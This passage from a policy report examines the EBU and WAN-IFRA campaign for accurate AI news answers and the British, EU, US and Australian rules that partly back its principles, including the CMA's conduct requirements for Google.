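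No AI company appears to have accepted any of the five principles or joined the formal dialogue the associations proposed. The EBU was talking to large technology companies in October 2025, but neither side appears to have published what they discussed or agreed. Radiodays Europe's account of its session on the campaign mentions no response from the companies.

There is also no documented case of a company changing a product because of the campaign. Such a case would be hard to prove, because a company that improved its citations in 2026 might have done so because of the BBC/EBU study, because a competitor had better ones, or because its engineers had already planned the work. The EBU could make its influence easier to judge by publishing which companies it has met, what it asked of them and what they refused.

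### Whether dialogue can work

The argument for dialogue is that AI companies have their own reasons to want accurate news. They need current reporting to answer questions about current events, and a fabricated quotation embarrasses them too. In the BBC's survey, people held both the AI company and the news outlet responsible for errors. According to the EBU, Pete Archer said when the study came out that the BBC wanted the assistants to succeed and was open to working with the companies.

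Some companies have become more willing to negotiate. Brooker (2026), in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*, reported that Google is exploring new types of AI partnership with publishers and has proposed an independent regulatory body in a policy paper on AI governance in the United States. OpenAI reached a commercial deal with the Brazilian newspaper Folha, according to Tobitt (2026) in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*.

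These examples are weaker evidence that dialogue works than they appear. Folha got its deal by settling a lawsuit, and the report on Google's plans came less than four weeks after a British regulator ordered the company to give publishers more control. Both examples also concern money and access, and a company can reach agreement on those without lowering its error rate.

Companies have less commercial reason to improve accuracy, because users reward only the improvements they notice. Few people open the sources an answer cites, so a company that paid for slower but better-checked answers could lose users to a faster competitor. Published error rates would weaken the incentive to favor speed over accuracy, but no company gains by being the first to publish unflattering rates.

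Individual publishers also have little leverage. If one newspaper withholds its report of an election, an assistant can use another's. When the BBC blocked ChatGPT, the assistant drew on the Guardian and Reuters instead.

Some news executives have lost patience. A. G. Sulzberger, publisher of the New York Times, told the World News Media Congress in June 2026 that the profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" towards AI companies, according to the Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)*. At the previous year's congress, the EBU and WAN-IFRA had invited those companies to talk. The Times has since joined the publishers' coalition SPUR.

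### The EBU's two approaches

The EBU has tried persuasion and compulsion at the same time. In the launch text that InPublishing carried in November 2025, Corbin said the campaign was "not about finger-pointing". Two weeks earlier the EBU had announced that it and its members were pressing European and national regulators to enforce existing laws. A DW report described both a call for governments to act and a campaign aimed at the companies.

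By July 2026 the EBU was asking for more than the enforcement of existing law. At the side event in Geneva it called for "concrete, and enforceable accountability" from AI companies on the accuracy of news, according to Advanced Television. The organisations behind the event made three formal requests to the UN dialogue, but none mentioned the accuracy of AI-generated news. The EBU itself asked for public service media to be recognised as a trust anchor.

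The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation made a more demanding request, that developers show any system affecting children is safe, accurate and effective before it reaches the market. A similar rule for news would require a company to test its assistant before release, instead of leaving broadcasters to find the faults afterwards. The EBU has not asked for such a rule, and the UN dialogue could not impose one, since only governments can make it binding.

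The EBU can negotiate with companies while lobbying for a law. Companies may offer more in talks if they expect to face a stricter rule should the talks fail. But for that to work, the EBU needs to say what rule it wants, and "enforceable accountability" does not specify a standard, an enforcer or a penalty.

### Britain's rules for Google

Britain has gone furthest in turning some of the campaign's demands into law, though only for one company. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google, which handles more than 90% of general searches in Britain, as having "strategic market status" in search. The designation means that Google has substantial and entrenched market power, and it allows the CMA to impose specific rules on the company.

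The CMA imposed its first rule on 3 June 2026. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to:

- let publishers withhold pages collected for search from both training and "grounding", which is the use of retrieved pages in an answer;
- refrain from penalising publishers that do so, for example by ranking them lower in ordinary search results;
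- give publishers figures on how users engage with their content in AI search features;
- take reasonable steps to attribute that content clearly and accurately, with a clear way for users to reach it;
- explain how it ensures and measures the factuality of its AI search features.

The controls cover Gemini as well as AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the duty to attribute covers only the AI features in search. All the duties apply only to what Google shows people in Britain. Most took effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI search features. Google's first compliance report is due by 3 January 2027, so it is too early to know whether the rule works.

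Even so, the events leading up to the rule are the best evidence that pressure from regulators can change a product. In February 2026 a senior Google executive called the opt-out a "huge engineering project", according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* (2026). In March Google announced that it was developing one, which the CMA took as a sign that the work was unlikely to be very onerous. Google then said it would offer the controls worldwide, according to Stan's *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026).

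The campaign probably deserves little credit for this change, because the CMA began investigating Google's position in search in January 2025, before the EBU and WAN-IFRA published their principles. The CMA may not deserve all the credit either, since the European Commission was investigating Google over the same issue by December 2025. Publishers outside Britain depend on Google's choice to extend the controls to them, because the British rule does not stop Google from withdrawing the controls elsewhere.

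The rule has gaps. The CMA forbids Google from paying someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but considers it reasonable for Google to use an open dataset that includes the site's pages, provided the compilers obtained them legally. A publisher can also agree to give up its right to opt out, because the CMA allows Google to negotiate agreements about using the controls. New deals with Google already prevent publishers from opting out of AI indexing, according to *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026).

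Such a deal may be reasonable if the publisher gets a good price. The CMA intended that the right to refuse would strengthen publishers' position in negotiations, and it may introduce further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value". But a small publisher that fears losing visibility may accept poor terms, in which case the right is worth little to it.

The CMA asked for much less on accuracy than the broadcasters want. Some of those it consulted wanted "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard. Google replied that such requirements could reduce clicks, and that it is difficult to determine which sources contributed significantly to an answer. The CMA left the design of the attribution to Google. Google must also explain how publishers can report missing or inaccurate attribution, which may help newsrooms more (CMA, *Publisher conduct requirement*, 2026).

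The CMA also decided against making Google publish factuality figures. According to PPC Land, it reasoned that users could not compare Google's figures with those of competitors that had published none, so Google might suffer for being the only one to disclose. This is a sound objection to a rule for one company, but it also supports requiring the same figures from every large assistant, because users could then compare them.

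On 17 June the CMA added another rule for Google, the *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), which requires it to rank organic (unpaid) results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI search features. In September the CMA proposed a screen on which Android and Chrome users would choose a search service from 12 options, including AI assistants. The proposal would also require clear attribution of publishers' work, according to Rijo (2026), in *CMA would put AI assistants on a 12-slot Google choice screen*. If the attribution requirement applies to every assistant on the screen, it could give ChatGPT or Perplexity a reason to improve attribution too. The CMA published responses to the proposal on 26 October and was still analysing them, according to its *Google’s general search services* (2026).

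For now, none of these rules binds OpenAI, Microsoft or Perplexity, which make three of the four assistants the broadcasters tested.

### Rules in the European Union

The EU has several laws that cover parts of the problem. The AI Act, which has the broadest reach, has since August 2025 required developers of general-purpose models, including those behind the main assistants, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the requirement in August 2026.

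In its template for the summary, the Commission asks developers to name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content taken. A national newspaper could find its website on the list, but a small local paper might not, and neither could tell which of its articles the developer had copied. The summary therefore helps only some publishers check whether companies have respected their refusals.

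Another part of the AI Act, Article 50(4), took effect on 2 August 2026 and applies to newsrooms that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) notes that the provision does not ban newsrooms from using AI. They must disclose AI-generated text unless it has undergone either human review or editorial control, and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that automatically posts AI summaries without review would need to label them.

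A chatbot's private reply to one user probably doesn't count as publication under Article 50(4). Chatbot developers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, but ChatGPT users already know that. Meeting both duties would not have alerted the Yle journalist that the pope in ChatGPT's answer was dead.

The Digital Services Act comes closer to the campaigners' concerns. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to public debate and media pluralism, and pay for a yearly independent audit. Google Search and Microsoft's Bing have had these duties since 2023. In March 2024 the Commission asked both how they were handling the risks of generative AI, including false statements.

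Regulators could therefore use the act against a search engine whose AI summaries regularly distort the news, but the act sets no acceptable error rate. Whether it covers standalone assistants depends largely on how the Commission classifies them. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold, and in early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. The EBU's lobbying could probably have the most effect on this decision, because designation would bring the most widely used assistant under existing duties without a new law.

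The Commission also opened a competition investigation on 9 December 2025 into whether Google used publishers' content for AI without compensating them appropriately or giving them a workable way to refuse. The case was still open in June 2026, according to PPC Land. If the Commission finds an infringement, it can order Google to change its conduct and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Such a case can address consent and payment, but it is poorly suited to dealing with wrong answers, because an inaccurate summary is not in itself an abuse of market power.

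### The United States and Australia

The United States has no federal rule comparable to Britain's. American publishers rely mainly on the courts, where they have brought competition cases as well as copyright ones. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google in September 2025, alleging that it coerces publishers into supplying content for AI systems while reducing visits to their sites. In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed a separate case, brought by the Helena World Chronicle, for lack of standing, without deciding whether using publishers' content for AI training breaks competition law.

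A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level description of their training data, including whether the data contain copyrighted material. This description is the closest American equivalent to the EU's training summary and, like that summary, does not let a publisher look up an article.

The FAIR News Act, which New York state legislators introduced in February 2026, would regulate newsrooms, not the developers of AI assistants, so it would do less for the campaign than its name suggests. According to NABET-CWA's *NewsGuild-CWA Supports NY FAIR News Act to Regulate AI in Journalism*, the bill would make news companies tell their workers how they use AI and add clear disclaimers to published content. The film and television directors' union DGA (2026) joined other unions in lobbying for it in May.

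In April 2026 the Australian government proposed the News Bargaining Incentive, under which large digital platforms that do not make commercial deals with news publishers would pay a charge of 2.25% of their Australian revenue. A platform with A$1 billion in Australian revenue would owe A$22.5 million, which gives it a reason to spend that money on deals instead. A government could use such a framework to enforce fair recognition without setting a price for each article, but a deal made to avoid the charge would not have to improve the platform's AI answers.

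### Which principles have legal backing

| Principle | Closest rule | Who must comply | Status in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Britain's publisher rule | Google | Mostly in force since 3 December | Publishers have to opt out |
| Fair recognition | Australia's News Bargaining Incentive | Large digital platforms | Introduced in April; status since then unclear | No price for the use of news in AI answers |
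| Attribution and accuracy | Britain's publisher rule | Google | In force since 3 December | No limit on errors |
| Plurality | Britain's fair ranking rule | Google | Imposed in June | Fair ranking may not produce a diverse selection |
| Dialogue | None | None | None | No company has to negotiate standards |

Consent and attribution have the strongest support, but even there the law gives publishers less than they asked for. The British rule, for example, allows publishers' content to be used until they object. The accuracy part of the attribution principle has hardly any backing, because Google must explain how it measures factuality but does not have to reach any particular level of it.

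Plurality has only indirect legal support. A search engine could rank every outlet by the same objective criteria and still draw most of its answers from five large ones. The Digital Services Act treats harm to media pluralism as a risk to reduce, which gives regulators some room to act, but it does not set how many outlets an assistant must use.

Fair recognition and dialogue have no direct legal backing in Britain, the EU or the United States. Copyright law may lead to payment in some cases, but no rule requires AI companies to pay for news because of its value to the public, or to agree standards with news organisations.

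The shared standards that the EBU and WAN-IFRA invited technology companies to discuss in May 2025 do have a precedent. In July 2025 the Commission published a code for general-purpose AI, which independent experts had drafted with contributions from developers, rightsholders and others. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it. Signing was voluntary, but the code gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It covers transparency, copyright and safety, but not the accuracy of news. Its adoption suggests that companies are more willing to agree to a code when a law gives them a reason to, and no such law supports the campaign's proposal.

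### The case against compulsion

A law on accuracy would need someone to decide which answers are accurate. That is easy when an assistant names a dead pope as the current one, but much harder when the complaint is that an answer about Gaza or immigration lacks context. The broadcasters' reviewers worked from the same instructions, but the rates at which they found significant issues still ranged from 26% to 67%. A company could easily challenge a fine based on judgements that varied so much. A government could also press its regulator to treat unwelcome criticism as an error.

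Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by regulating how companies check their answers. They could require companies to submit to independent tests, publish the results, keep records of the pages an assistant used and respond to complaints. They could also require links that work and support the text beside them. An inspector can check whether a cited page exists without taking a side in a political dispute. Such rules would not catch every misleading answer, but missing and faulty sources were the most common type of serious fault in the BBC/EBU study.

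State influence is a more serious objection to the EBU's request about trust anchors. If each country's AI framework gives its public broadcaster a special role, the government must define that role and decide which broadcaster qualifies. This may be harmless where the broadcaster is independent. But the EBU's members included Russian state broadcasters until it suspended them in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. A rule that favoured EBU members would have promoted their reports too.

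A safer rule would favour any outlet, whoever owns it, that corrects its errors and meets published tests of editorial independence applied by a body outside government. Private newspapers could qualify, but a state broadcaster controlled by its government would not. The rule would also be easier to reconcile with Britain's demand for non-discriminatory ranking than a preference based on public ownership. But it would give the EBU's members less than they asked for in Geneva, because they would have to compete for the status.

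Compulsion could also help the largest AI companies by raising costs for their competitors. Measuring one assistant's error rate in 14 languages to within three percentage points would take about 9,600 answers. If a reviewer spent two hours checking each answer, the work would take 19,200 hours, or about a year for ten full-time reviewers. Google could easily afford that, but a new company might have to launch in fewer languages or not at all.

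Existing rules deal with this mainly by exempting smaller companies. Britain's publisher rule binds only Google, the strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to services with at least 45 million users, and small developers can list fewer domains under the AI Act's template. So people who use a smaller company's assistant get less protection from its errors. Public funding for shared tests would reduce the cost and let regulators cover more companies.

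Finally, a company can avoid a rule by withdrawing the service it covers. After Canada passed a law in 2023 requiring large platforms to pay for news, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there. AI companies might drop publishers that cost too much and rely on free sources, which could make answers worse. They would find it harder than Meta did to drop all news, because people use Facebook for many other reasons, while an assistant that cannot answer questions about current events is noticeably less useful. Companies are most likely to withdraw over payment rules in small countries, where they lose little by leaving, and much less likely to do so over a duty to publish error rates or provide working links across a market as large as the EU.
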